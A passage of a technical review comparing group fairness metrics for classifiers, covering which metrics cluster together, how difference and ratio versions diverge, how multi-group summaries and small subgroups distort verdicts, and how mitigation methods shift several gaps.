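Their headline figure is that a median of 62% of metrics indicated that a dataset was unfair. This is the median of 14 percentages, seven for the 26 classification metrics and seven for the four dataset metrics, so the four count as much as the 26. For the classification metrics alone, the median is 54%. On either figure, a metric picked at random would have roughly even odds of indicating that a typical dataset was unfair.

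Some of this disagreement comes from the cut-offs and has little to do with fairness. Eight of the 26 metrics gave the same result on all seven datasets. Selection rate, for example, always came out "unfair", because in this list it means the share of all people who receive a positive decision, with an ideal value of 0. It doesn't compare groups, so a lender that approved 44 of 100 applicants in each group would score 0.44 and be rated unfair.

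At least one of the paper's verdicts is wrong. On the German data, the paper lists the difference in true positive rates as fair and the difference in false negative rates as unfair. The two differences are equal in size, so a symmetrical cut-off must give them the same verdict. Elsewhere, the paper reports their median values as −0.077 and 0.077, so both should have been listed as fair.

Verdicts agreed much better within clusters. For six of the seven clusters, the median agreement across datasets was 100%. Two of the six are easy cases, since the selection rate is alone in its cluster and the between-group indices are almost always close to 0. The largest cluster is more informative. All eight of its metrics agreed on four datasets, seven agreed on the German data, and six agreed on Adult and on school grades.

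### A test of which metrics respond to the data

Majumder and colleagues wanted to drop metrics that barely vary on any dataset, because such metrics carry little information. They measured each metric's interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of its 25 values, on COMPAS, heart disease and German credit. They highlighted ranges above 0.35 standard deviations, halfway between common definitions of a small and a medium effect. Ranges in the individual-fairness and between-group clusters mostly fell below this threshold, so the researchers concluded that reviewers shouldn't criticise a paper for leaving those metrics out.

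The metrics have different scales, which weakens this test. On the German data, the generalized entropy index had a median of 0.076 and an interquartile range of 0.011, while the disparate impact ratio had a median of 0.836 and an interquartile range of 0.120. The second range is 11 times as large as the first, but each is about 14% of its median. Majumder and colleagues called the cluster containing the between-group coefficient of variation insensitive, but on COMPAS that metric's interquartile range was 0.049, almost the same as the 0.050 for the statistical parity difference.

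The test also measures how a metric's value changes with a new random split, when a good metric should change little. Testing whether the value changes when a model starts treating one group worse would be more useful.

### A thousand models at a time

Models trained on random splits of the same data tend to be similar, which makes correlations between their metrics hard to estimate. In *Finding Representative Group Fairness Metrics Using Correlation Estimations*, Anahideh, Nezami and Asudeh (2021) varied the training data to make their models differ. They divided the data into four cells by group and outcome, drew a random number between 0 and 1 for each cell, and scaled the four numbers to sum to 1. If the numbers were 0.9, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2, for example, the cells would supply 45%, 15%, 30% and 10% of a new training set. They drew people at random from each cell in those proportions, trained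 a model on them, and computed 16 fairness metrics on a separate test set.

They sampled 1,000 models this way, discarded any with an accuracy below 50%, and calculated Pearson's correlation for each pair of metrics. They repeated the whole procedure 30 times with new splits and averaged the correlations. If the correlation for some pair has a standard deviation of s across L rounds, the 95% margin of error for its average is

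1.96 × s / √L

With s = 0.1 and 30 rounds, the margin is about 0.04. That is far more precise than ten splits can provide, but it covers only the randomness of splitting and sampling one dataset, so it doesn't show that the same correlation would appear on another dataset.

The method also produces many models that nobody would use. About 24% of people in the Adult data earn more than $50,000, so a model that predicts a low income for everyone is right 76% of the time. A model with 55% accuracy would be much worse but still pass the filter. If metrics correlate differently among good and bad models, the averages will partly reflect the bad ones.

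To choose a short list, Anahideh and colleagues pick a metric at random as a representative. They group with it every metric whose correlation with it is at least τ, a threshold the user sets. They then remove that group and repeat with the remaining metrics until none are left. They run the whole procedure many times and keep the shortest list of representatives. Checking every possible grouping would be too slow even for a few dozen metrics.

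The threshold applies to the correlation between a member and its representative, but not to the correlation between two members. If two metrics correlate with the representative at r₁ and r₂, their correlation with each other can be as low as

r₁r₂ − √[(1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)]

Anahideh and colleagues used τ = 0.5 to draw their clusters. The minimum is then −0.5, so two metrics could share a representative and still tend to conflict. Only a threshold above about 0.71 guarantees that all members of a cluster are positively correlated.

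### More flexible models, weaker correlations

Anahideh and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, Adult, German credit and bank marketing data with five types of classifier: logistic regression, support vector machines, random forests, k-nearest neighbours and neural networks. The correlations changed when they switched only the classifier, and also when they switched only the dataset.

Metrics were generally less correlated for neural networks than for the other classifiers, so neural networks needed more representative metrics. Linear models needed fewer. For example, logistic regression needed fewer than a random forest on the German data, as did a linear support vector machine on COMPAS. Adding hidden layers and nodes to a neural network tended to raise the number.

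Anahideh and colleagues attribute this to flexibility. A neural network can draw a more complicated boundary between approvals and refusals, so it has more ways to change one metric without changing another. Randomness in training might have a similar effect, because noise weakens correlations. The experiments don't separate the two explanations. Either way, a short list of metrics that works for logistic regression may be too short for a neural network.

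Equal opportunity and the false negative rate difference measure the same gap with opposite signs, so closing one closes the other. The researchers found a strong negative correlation between them and wrongly warned that improving one would make the other worse. Their table of definitions takes the absolute value of both gaps, which would have made the two metrics identical, so they must have kept the signs in their calculations.

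The same applies to the differences in precision and in false discovery rate. Such pairs inflate the number of representatives, because no metric can correlate positively with both members of a pair. The method would return at least two representatives even if all the other metrics were interchangeable.

### Do clusters carry over to a new setting?

Miron, Tolan and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing multiple metrics of group fairness in data-driven decision making*, tested this on the COMPAS and German credit datasets, and on data about 30,000 Taiwanese credit-card customers and 4,753 juvenile offenders in Catalonia. They grouped people by different sensitive attributes, which gave eight settings. In each setting, they trained seven types of classifier, computed 13 rates for every group, and clustered the rates by how they correlated across groups and classifiers.

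Every setting produced two or three clusters. For COMPAS by race, one cluster contained measures of success, such as accuracy, precision and the true positive rate. The other contained the four error rates and the share of people predicted to reoffend. This division is partly due to how the metrics are defined. Each of the four error rates is 1 minus one of the success rates, so each such pair has a correlation of −1, and a method that takes the sign of the correlation into account will separate them on any dataset.

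Miron and colleagues also found that two combinations of the 13 rates captured 95% of the variation on average. Such a small number is unsurprising here too, because nearly all the rates for one group can be calculated from its base rate, true positive rate and false positive rate, and the base rate hardly changes from one classifier to another.

To compare two settings, they listed the correlations between all pairs of rates in each setting, then correlated the two lists. A value near 1 means that the same rates rise and fall together in both settings.

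| Settings compared | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Catalonia by sex and COMPAS by sex | 0.91 |
| Catalonia by sex and Catalonia by foreign status | 0.84 |
| German credit by personal status and COMPAS by race | 0.53 |
| Taiwan by sex and COMPAS by sex | 0.34 |
| COMPAS by sex and COMPAS by race | 0.30 |
| German credit by foreign-worker status and COMPAS by sex | 0.07 |

Across all 28 pairs of settings, the median is about 0.35. The 0.30 within COMPAS is especially informative because only the grouping changed, while the data and the types of classifier stayed the same. A court that had found two metrics redundant when comparing men with women couldn't assume they were also redundant when comparing racial groups.

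Miron and colleagues suggest that the values for German credit are low because a positive prediction there helps the person, whereas in the other three datasets it counts against them. This doesn't explain the results for Taiwan, where predictions of default also count against people but the similarities to the other settings were just as low, between 0.16 and 0.34.

Unlike the other two studies, Miron and colleagues' study clustered the rates for each group, such as the false positive rate for Black defendants, not the gaps between groups. Two rates can move together while the gaps in them don't, so the results are only indirect evidence about fairness metrics, though they are good evidence that relationships between rates depend on the setting.

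A simpler check is whether the same algorithm scores best on two metrics. Jones and colleagues reported which of seven unadjusted algorithms was fairest by equal opportunity and by disparate impact in eight settings. The same algorithm was fairest by both metrics in six settings, but four of those used artificial datasets generated in similar ways, and a support vector machine was fairest in all four. In the four settings with real data, the metrics agreed on Adult by sex and on the *Titanic*, and disagreed on German credit and on Adult by race.

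Even when metrics ranked the same model as fairest, they could differ on how fair it was. In Jones and colleagues' study, equal opportunity scores were mostly high and varied little between datasets, whereas disparate impact varied a lot and seldom reached 0.8.

### Why selection rates often follow error rates

The largest disagreement between the studies concerns selection-rate and error-rate metrics, which Majumder and colleagues put in one cluster and Friedler and colleagues found apart. Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Fairness Metrics*, ran no experiments, but their algebra helps to explain it. They start from the identity that gives a group's selection rate from its base rate b, true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR). Subtracting group B's version from group A's gives

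selection-rate gap = b_B × (TPR gap) + (1 − b_B) × (FPR gap) + (b_A − b_B) × (TPR_A − FPR_A)

In one of Garg and colleagues' examples, a lender has 60 applicants from an orange group and 40 from a blue group. The base rates are 0.67 and 0.50, the true positive rates are 0.70 and 0.40, and the false positive rates are 0.40 and 0.20. The lender approves 60% of the orange group and 30% of the blue group. Of that 30-point gap, 15 points come from the difference in true positive rates, 10 from the difference in false positive rates, and 5 from the difference in base rates.

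When a researcher retrains one algorithm on many splits of one dataset, the base rates hardly change and the last term stays nearly constant. The selection-rate gap is then roughly a constant plus a weighted average of the two error-rate gaps, so it usually rises and falls with them. If a study compares algorithms that differ a lot in accuracy, the last term varies too, and the selection-rate gap follows the error-rate gaps less closely.

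This makes Friedler and colleagues' result the more surprising one, since they also correlated runs of one algorithm on one dataset at a time. They may have found it because they correlated averages across groups, which mostly reflect accuracy, instead of gaps between groups.

Precision behaves differently. In another example from Garg and colleagues, two groups of 100 people have scores of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. People with the same score are equally likely to turn out positive in either group. The table shows the gaps between the groups when a lender approves everyone above one of two thresholds.

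| Gap (orange minus blue) | Threshold 0.49 | Threshold 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 0 | 0.20 |
| True positive rate | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| False positive rate | −0.06 | 0.13 |
| Precision | 0.08 | 0 |

Raising the threshold opens a gap in selection rates and true positive rates but closes the gap in precision. Across lenders that differed only in their thresholds, selection rates and true positive rates would appear to belong together and to conflict with precision.

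### Which groupings recur

| Gaps compared | Friedler and colleagues | Majumder and colleagues | Anahideh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate difference and ratio | Together | Together | Varies with data and model |
| Selection rate and true positive rate | Apart | Together | Together on German credit |
| True positive rate and precision | Together | Apart | Equalized odds and predictive parity nearly uncorrelated (0.02) on German credit |
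| False omission rate and selection rate | Together | Apart | Varies with data and model |
| Overall accuracy and true positive rate | Together | Apart | Varies with data and model |

The difference and the ratio of selection rates form the most dependable group, but also the least interesting one, because their definitions guarantee it. Among the groups that the definitions don't guarantee, the one that combines selection rates with true and false positive rates has the best support. The two clustering studies support it, and *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) found positive correlations between statistical parity, equal opportunity and average odds differences when developers adjust models for fairness.

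Both clustering studies and the algebra also give reasonable evidence for keeping precision separate from that group. The false omission rate followed selection rates in one study and overall error in another, so neither result is enough reason to drop it.

### What a replication would need

A new study should start by removing exact duplicates, so that it doesn't report them as discoveries or conflicts. *One Table, Many Queries* (2026), which is about models that generate and complete tables of data, not about fairness, audited 29 quality metrics for generated data and found 17 clusters. Four of the metrics were exact restatements of others, and a review of what each metric meant justified removing only five more. By contrast, Majumder and colleagues' advice would leave a user with at most seven of 26 metrics.

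The remaining metrics should all measure distance from equality. For a difference, this is the absolute value, and for a ratio it can be the absolute value of the logarithm, which treats 0.80 and 1.25 as equally unfair. A positive correlation between two metrics would then always mean that they tend to rank the same models as fairer, and a negative correlation that they tend to rank models in opposite orders.

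The models should vary as real candidate models do, including in their algorithms and decision thresholds. The data should also vary, including in how rare the positive outcome is, because Brzezinski and colleagues found that this rarity affects how stable each metric is. A correlation estimated on balanced data may not hold in fraud detection, where nearly every case is negative.

Even datasets with the same name can differ. Majumder and colleagues' version of COMPAS has 7,214 people. Anahideh and colleagues kept 5,875, all Black or white, and predicted only violent reoffending. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (2024) found that choices in preparing data changed which models looked fairest, and that rankings by demographic parity were more stable than rankings by equalized odds. So whether two metrics agree might depend on how the data was prepared.

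More datasets would help only if they differ from the old ones. *Bias Begins with Data* (2025) gives a method for selecting dissimilar datasets from a large collection. It starts with the dataset whose results for several fairness algorithms correlate least with the results on all the others, then repeatedly adds the one with the lowest average correlation with those already chosen. *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective* (2025) compares a new family of metrics with established ones, using Adult and COMPAS as well as newer data from a US survey of high-school students, US census income records and Brazilian exam results.

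Models that predict a quantity, such as a salary, have no confusion matrix, so studies of them must estimate the fairness metrics, and different estimators can disagree. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Sensitivity of Density-Ratio Estimation Based Fairness Measurement* (2025) compared two estimators of the same metric, a counterpart of sufficiency, on three datasets. The rank correlations between them were −0.32, −0.38 and −0.04. A low correlation between two different metrics may therefore come more from the estimation than from a real difference between the metrics.

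Finally, many models differ too little in fairness to be ranked reliably. *A Comparative Benchmark of Fairness Metrics in Machine Learning* (Shahariar, 2025) compared nine classifiers on COMPAS and Adult and found that differences in their fairness rankings were often not statistically significant. When two metrics order such models differently, the difference may be noise. A replication could allow for this by clustering the metrics on half of its datasets and choosing one metric to represent each cluster. On the other half, it could count how often a representative reverses a statistically significant ranking by a metric it replaces.

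## Can two versions of one metric give opposite verdicts?

The ratio and difference versions of a metric can lead to different conclusions about whether a model is fair, and about which of two models is fairer. Friedler and colleagues treated DI (the ratio) and CV (the difference) as near equivalents, however, because both compare the same two selection rates.

### The ratio score is a rescaled difference

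Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, worked out how the two versions are related. Take any rate, such as the false positive rate, and call its values in two groups M₀ and M₁. The difference score is

ε_d = |M₁ − M₀|

and the ratio score is

ε_r = 1 − (smaller rate / larger rate)

or 0 if both rates are 0. Both scores are 0 when the groups have equal rates, and neither can exceed 1. Putting the ratio score over a common denominator gives

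ε_r = (larger rate − smaller rate) / larger rate = ε_d / max(M₀, M₁)

No rate can exceed 1, so dividing by the larger rate never makes the score smaller. A model with a ratio score of at most 0.1 must therefore also have a difference score of at most 0.1. (Yeh and colleagues extend this guarantee to any smaller tolerance, but that is a slip, and their proof covers only 0.1 and above.)

The reverse doesn't hold. In the paper's example, a tool wrongly labels as high-risk 2% of Black defendants who would not reoffend and 1% of white defendants who would not. The difference score is 0.01, which would pass almost any cut-off, but the ratio score is 0.5 because the Black defendants are twice as likely to get the wrong label.

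The two scores can also rank models in opposite orders. Compare that tool with a much harsher one:

| Tool | False positive rate, Black defendants | False positive rate, white defendants | Difference score | Ratio score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Harsh | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.17 |

The cautious tool is fairer by the difference, but the harsh tool is fairer by the ratio. Among 10,000 defendants of each race who would not reoffend, the cautious tool wrongly flags 100 more Black defendants than white defendants, and the harsh tool wrongly flags 500 more. The difference measures how many more people are harmed in one group, while the ratio measures how much likelier the harm is in that group. *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis* (2026) similarly reports that a difference, a ratio and a third measure based on sample size can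 rank five face-recognition classifiers differently.

A system can improve on one score while getting worse on the other. Moonesinghe and Beckles (2015), in *Measuring health disparities*, point out that this can happen when a disease becomes rarer or more common in both populations being compared. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, found a case in models that predict defaults on agricultural loans. An adjustment meant to equalise the predictions raised the predicted default rate from about 2% to between 16% and 19% for every type of business. The ratio of the partnerships' rate to the corporations' rate rose from 0.65 to 1.04, close to equality, while the largest gap between business types grew from 0.009 to 0.031. Part of this conflict arises because the ratio compares only two business types, while the difference covers all of them.

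Researchers often choose between the two versions out of habit. Yeh and colleagues asked five teams that had trained models with one of the versions why they chose it, and all five said they had used the difference version because earlier papers had.

### Accuracy and error rates behave differently

To see how far the scores diverge in practice, Yeh and colleagues drew the coefficients of a logistic regression at random 1.5 million times for each setting and plotted every model's two scores. They compared Black and white defendants in COMPAS, and Democratic and Republican speakers in LIAR, a collection of statements labelled as lies or not.

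For accuracy, the points fell almost on a straight line in every setting, so either score nearly determined the other. For false positive and false negative rates, the points spread over much of the algebraically possible area.

This happens because the possible ratio scores depend on the range of the underlying rates. If both groups' rates lie between a and b and the difference score is ε_d, the ratio score must lie between ε_d / b and ε_d / (a + ε_d). The table shows the possible ratio scores when the difference score is 0.05.

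| Range of the groups' rates | Lowest ratio score | Highest ratio score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 to 0.94 | 0.053 | 0.056 |
| 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| 0.01 to 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.05 | 1 |

The second row shows the range of accuracy in the experiment for models without access to the sensitive attribute. The error rates ran from 0 to 1, as in the last row.

Yeh and colleagues suggest estimating the ratio score by the midpoint of its possible range. They give a maximum error of (1 − a/b) / 2, which is 0.29 for rates between a = 0.30 and b = 0.70. This is too high. The correct maximum is (1 − √(a/b))² / 2, or 0.06 for the same rates, which fits the nearly straight line in their plots much better.

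Removing race or party from the inputs limited the difference scores for error rates, but the ratio scores still ranged from 0 to 1. A developer could therefore meet a cut-off on the difference just by removing the sensitive attribute, and still have a model that makes mistakes several times as often in one group as in another.

Most randomly drawn models are useless, so the plots exaggerate how much disagreement a buyer would see among real models. The COMPAS scores had false positive rates of 45% and 23%, which give a difference score of 0.22 and a ratio score of 0.49, both far from equality.

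Yeh and colleagues also trained models to be fair. When they added a penalty for one score or the other, both kinds ended up along nearly the same line. The choice of score mattered more when they used an algorithm that enforces a fixed limit with high confidence. On COMPAS, models with a limit on the difference in false negative rates had widely varying ratio scores, while models with a limit on the ratio stayed close to a line.

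### Ratios near zero

Yeh and colleagues recommend the ratio unless the application gives a reason to prefer the difference, and they advise anyone who uses the difference to report both. The one-way guarantee supports this advice. But *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (2015) recommends the opposite. In its tests, ratios were very sensitive to imbalances in group size and in the share of positive outcomes. With 10% positive outcomes and 90% of people in one group, ratio measures indicated high discrimination in data that contained almost none.

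The ratio score is least reliable when errors are very rare. Suppose two groups each contain 1,000 people who would not reoffend, and a tool wrongly flags none of them. The ratio score is 0, which is perfect. If the tool wrongly flags one person, the ratio score jumps to 1, the worst possible value, while the difference score rises only to 0.001.

Two disparities can rank in opposite orders depending on whether each is measured as a difference or as a ratio. *FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) tested AI models that answer questions about photographs of faces, counting how often each model gave an answer that would disadvantage the person shown. On health-care questions, InternVL3 did so for 0.1% of questions about Asian faces and 0.9% of those about Black faces. The gap is only 0.8 percentage points, but the second rate is nine times the first. Llama 3.2 Vision had rates of 46.2%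 for women and 58.0% for men, a much larger gap of 11.8 points but a ratio of 1.3.

The factor of nine is sensitive to single answers. The test set had 171 Asian faces and six health-care questions that counted towards this rate, which gives 1,026 answers. A rate of 0.1% is therefore about one answer. One more such answer would have cut the factor to about 4.6, and one fewer would have made it infinite. The gap would have moved by about 0.1 percentage points in either case.

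A remedy is to set a floor. Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, prefers ratios because a small difference can hide a disproportionate harm, but notes that negligible fluctuations can dominate a ratio when both rates are close to zero. Than therefore divides by the second group's rate or by a fixed constant c, whichever is larger. The same idea turns Yeh and colleagues' score into

ε_d / max(M₀, M₁, c)

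With c = 0.01, the tool that wrongly flags one person in 1,000 scores 0.1 instead of 1, and the tool with rates of 0.02 and 0.01 still scores 0.5. Whoever chooses c must decide how rare a harm must be before its unequal distribution stops mattering.

### Counting approvals or refusals

Ratios also depend on which outcome the analyst counts, and a floor doesn't solve this problem. The lender from the worked example approves 50% of group A and 38% of group B, a ratio of 0.76, which fails the conventional cut-off of 0.8. It refuses 50% of group A and 62% of group B, a ratio of 0.81, so the same decisions pass if the analyst counts refusals instead. The difference between the two groups' rates is 0.12 in both cases.

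Error rates have the same problem. True positive rates of 0.98 and 0.99 give a ratio score of 0.01, but the corresponding false negative rates of 0.02 and 0.01 give a score of 0.5. Advice to "use the ratio" for equal opportunity is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which of the two rates to use.

As an outcome becomes rarer, the ratio between two groups' rates of experiencing it tends to grow, while the ratio between their rates of avoiding it tends to shrink. Scanlan (2014), in *Race and Mortality Revisited*, argues that this pattern has misled research on health disparities for decades. In Scanlan's example, 20% of an advantaged group and 37% of a disadvantaged group fail a test. Lowering the pass mark cuts these rates to 5% and about 13%.

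| Pass mark | Ratio of failure rates | Ratio of pass rates | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1.85 | 1.27 | 17 |
| Low | 2.60 | 1.09 | 8 |

The easier test looks less fair if you compare failure rates and fairer if you compare pass rates. The difference between the groups' rates also shrinks, so in this case it gives the same verdict as the pass rates.

US mammography figures show the same reversal. Between 1990 and 1998, the share of women over 40 who had mammograms rose from 52.7% to 68.0% among white women and from 45.2% to 60.2% among Hispanic women. The ratio of the white rate to the Hispanic rate fell from 1.17 to 1.13, but Hispanic women went from being 1.16 times as likely as white women to go without a mammogram to 1.24 times as likely. The difference between the two groups' rates barely changed, from 7.5 to 7.8 percentage points.

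### More than two groups

With two groups, an analyst gets one gap. With four there are six pairs to compare, and with ten there are 45, so most studies boil the gaps down to a single number. Monnier, George and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Base Metric*, separate this into three choices:

- **Comparison:** the analyst compares each subgroup with every other subgroup, or with the average.
- **Weighting:** all gaps may count equally, or some may count more. Extra weight for large subgroups reduces noise, and extra weight for small ones protects people whom an average would overlook.
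- **Aggregation:** the summary may be the largest gap, the total or average gap, or the share of gaps above some tolerance.

Every combination gives a perfect score when all subgroups have the same rate. Once the rates differ, the choices can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models have these true positive rates for four subgroups of equal size:

| Subgroup | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.80 | 0.82 |
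| White women | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Black men | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Black women | 0.60 | 0.64 |

Model 1 treats three subgroups alike and one much worse. Model 2 divides people by race, with a slightly smaller gap.

| Summary | Model 1 | Model 2 | Fairer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gap between two subgroups | 0.20 | 0.18 | Model 2 |
| Average gap over all six pairs | 0.10 | 0.12 | Model 1 |
| Average gap, with triple weight for pairs that include Black women | 0.15 | 0.12 | Model 2 |
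| Average distance from the mean | 0.075 | 0.09 | Model 1 |
| Share of pairs more than 0.10 apart | 50% | 67% | Model 1 |
| Share of pairs more than 0.19 apart | 50% | 0% | Model 2 |

All six rows use the same eight rates and the same idea of fairness, equal opportunity. The rankings differ because the formulas weigh one badly served subgroup against two moderately badly served ones differently.

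Monnier and colleagues found such reversals on real data. They trained seven models on the Adult data and compared true positive rates across ten subgroups defined by sex and race. Each model was the fairest by at least one summary of the gaps. A support vector machine with a radial kernel was the fairest when judged by its largest gap, but the least fair when judged by the share of gaps above a tolerance.

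They also generated 1,000 random sets of subgroup rates and ranked the sets with different summaries. With four subgroups, Kendall's rank correlations between the summaries ranged from 0.73 to 0.87, so two summaries put about 7% to 14% of pairs of sets in opposite orders. With eight subgroups, the correlations fell to between 0.49 and 0.79, or about 11% to 26% of pairs in opposite orders. These percentages are only a rough guide because real models don't produce random rates. But adding a sensitive attribute multiplies the number of subgroups, which probably makes the choice of summary more important.

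Most published work takes the largest gap. Monnier and colleagues think the choice of summary should depend on the harm. For wrongful detention, they suggest one that penalises large gaps between particular subgroups, and for broad income inequality, they suggest one that adds up all the gaps.

### Small subgroups exaggerate unfairness

In *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022), Lum, Zhang and Bower showed that all these summaries tend to overstate the true disparity when subgroups are small, because chance differences between subgroups look like unfairness.

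Suppose a model is right 80% of the time for everybody, and an analyst tests it on 100 subgroups of 50 people. Each subgroup's measured accuracy has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or 5.7 percentage points. The gap between the highest and lowest measured accuracies will average about 28 points by chance, even though the model is equally accurate for every subgroup.

For one summary, the variance of the subgroups' rates, Lum and colleagues derived the exact size of the error:

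expected observed variance = true variance + average squared standard error

In the example, the true variance is 0 and the expected observed variance is 0.0032. Subtracting an estimate of the last term removes the error. Bootstrap intervals, which analysts compute by repeatedly resampling the data, need a second correction because resampling adds more chance variation. In Lum and colleagues' simulations, uncorrected 95% intervals contained the true variance at most 15% of the time. With both corrections, they contained it at least 93% of the time.

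The correction can change a verdict. Lum and colleagues trained a model on the Adult data and compared true positive rates by race and by age. The uncorrected intervals indicated a clear disparity in both cases, but the corrected intervals included zero. Some subgroups defined by race and sex contain fewer than 50 people in the whole dataset, and only the high earners among them count towards a true positive rate. The seven models that Monnier and colleagues ranked may therefore differ partly by chance. The conflicts between summaries, however, come from the formulas, because every summary used the same measured rates.

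Narla found an extreme case in COMPAS, where the test set had seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. A rate calculated from one person can only be 0 or 1. One model's equalized odds difference was 1.000, the maximum, with all groups included, but 0.296 without groups of fewer than 30 people.

Counting or leaving out the same eight people, out of 1,235, reversed the verdict on an attempt to make another model fairer. The attempt seemed to widen the largest gap in selection rates from 0.545 to 0.714 when they were counted, but narrowed it from 0.385 to 0.187 when they were left out. However, Lum and colleagues warn that leaving out small groups can further marginalise people who are already marginalised. A model could then treat Native American defendants terribly without affecting the score.

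### When a variant adds something new

Monnier and colleagues consider the choice between a difference and a ratio fairly minor when there are only two groups, while Yeh and colleagues consider it a serious risk. Both can be right, because the ratio score is the difference score divided by the larger of the two groups' rates. If that larger rate hardly changes from model to model, the two scores give almost the same information. It varies by about 6% among models whose higher group accuracy is between 0.80 and 0.85, but fourfold among models whose higher false positive rate is between 0.01 and 0.04.

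The level of the rates also determines which cut-off is stricter. AIF360's usual cut-offs, which Majumder and colleagues used for their verdicts, are 0.1 for a difference and 0.8 for a ratio. A pair of rates falls below the ratio cut-off when the gap is more than a fifth of the larger rate:

| Larger rate | Gap needed to fail the ratio cut-off | Gap needed to fail the difference cut-off |
|---|---|---|
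| 0.02 | More than 0.004 | Impossible |
| 0.10 | More than 0.02 | Impossible |
| 0.50 | More than 0.10 | More than 0.10 |
| 0.90 | More than 0.18 | More than 0.10 |

The two cut-offs are equivalent only when the larger rate is 0.50. The ratio cut-off is stricter when the larger rate is below 0.50, and the difference cut-off is stricter when it is above. The lender's approval rates of 0.50 and 0.38 fail both tests, but its refusal rates of 0.62 and 0.50 fail only the difference test.

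Friedler and colleagues' rule therefore can't settle for every setting whether a variant is redundant. An employer that hires about half of its applicants would lose little by dropping either version. A bank whose fraud detector wrongly flags 2% of one group and 1% of another would pass every cut-off on the difference, and only the ratio would show that one group faces twice the risk of a false flag.

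## Do metrics still agree after a model is changed to improve one of them?

Two metrics can rise and fall together across existing models because those models differ in ways that affect both. A mitigation method that targets one metric may change a model in a way that affects only that metric. A developer who improves one metric and hopes the others will follow therefore needs evidence from models that have already undergone mitigation.

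The worry is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (2022) argues that making an algorithm satisfy a fairness metric often fails to produce the fair outcomes that motivated the metric's use, and can harm the people it was meant to protect. In the earlier example, the developer closed the selection-rate gap by giving loans to 17 people who couldn't repay them.

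### Equalising the lender's selection rates

A more sensible developer would have the original lender approve 44 people from each group, as in the example that widened the gap in false omission rates. That means six fewer people from group A, four of whom would have repaid, and six more from group B, two of whom repay. The other rates change as well:

| Rate | A before | B before | Gap | A after | B after | Gap |
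|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0 |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| False omission rate | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0 |

One gap closes, four widen, and accuracy stays equal. Some conflict was unavoidable. With A's rate minus B's as the gap, equal selection rates require

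0.3 × (TPR gap) + 0.7 × (FPR gap) = −0.20 × (TPR_A − FPR_A)

The right-hand side is negative for any model that approves good borrowers in group A more often than bad ones. At least one of the two error-rate gaps must then be negative, so group B has the higher rate of that error.

The result looks different if the developer starts from the stricter lender, which refuses five more members of group B who would have repaid:

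| Stage | Selection-rate gap | True-positive-rate gap |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter lender | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| After approving those five people | 0.12 | 0 |
| After equalising selection rates | 0 | 0.15, now in favour of B |

Both gaps shrink in the first step. In the second, the selection-rate gap keeps shrinking, but the other gap reopens in the opposite direction. Someone who compared only the first and last rows would conclude that both metrics had improved. Whether two metrics agree during mitigation can therefore depend on how biased the model was at the start and how much mitigation the developer applies.

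### Eight methods on 32 tasks

The best evidence for agreement comes from *Software Fairness Dilemma*, which tested eight mitigation methods on 32 tasks. Each task paired one of four types of model with a dataset and a single sensitive attribute. The researchers ran each method 20 times per task and recorded the average change in three metrics: the statistical parity difference, the equal opportunity difference (the gap in true positive rates) and the average odds difference. This gave 256 average changes per metric. These changes were positively correlated across all three metrics, so a method that cut one gap a lot tended to do the same for the others.

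Some of this follows from the definitions, because the average odds difference includes the gap in true positive rates. The methods' effects on each group help explain the rest. They significantly lowered the advantaged group's selection rate in 133 of the 256 cases and raised it in 19. They raised the disadvantaged group's selection rate in 164 cases and lowered it in 8. True and false positive rates followed the same pattern. A lender would produce this pattern by raising its approval threshold for the advantaged group and lowering it for the disadvantaged group, which moves all three rates in the same direction within each group.

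The researchers call this a zero-sum trade-off because one group's gains came with losses for the other. Earlier studies of image and text models had found "levelling down", in which mitigation closed gaps by making results worse for everyone. A metric that measures only the gap gives the same score in both cases.

As a possible solution, the researchers applied the most advanced of the eight methods to the disadvantaged group alone. That group kept its gains, the advantaged group lost nothing, and the overall selection rate was only about 0.01 higher than when they applied the method to everyone. A lender might accept the higher rate, but an employer with a fixed number of jobs couldn't.

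The overall correlations also hide differences between methods. The gaps below come from each group's average rates across the 32 tasks:

| Method | Selection-rate gap | True-positive-rate gap | False-positive-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.141 | 0.099 | 0.105 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.108 | 0.005 | 0.099 |
| Equalized-odds post-processing | 0.073 | 0.029 | 0.036 |
| Reweighing | 0.061 | −0.015 | 0.024 |

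Adversarial debiasing trains a model to make predictions that depend less on the sensitive attribute. On average, it almost closed the gap in true positive rates but barely changed the gap in false positive rates. Reweighing slightly reversed the gap in true positive rates but left a selection-rate gap of 0.061, much like the second step in the lender example. These gaps are between averages across tasks, so disparities in opposite directions on different tasks partly cancel out.

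None of the study's metrics involved precision or the false omission rate, where the lender example would lead one to expect trouble.

### How many metrics improve

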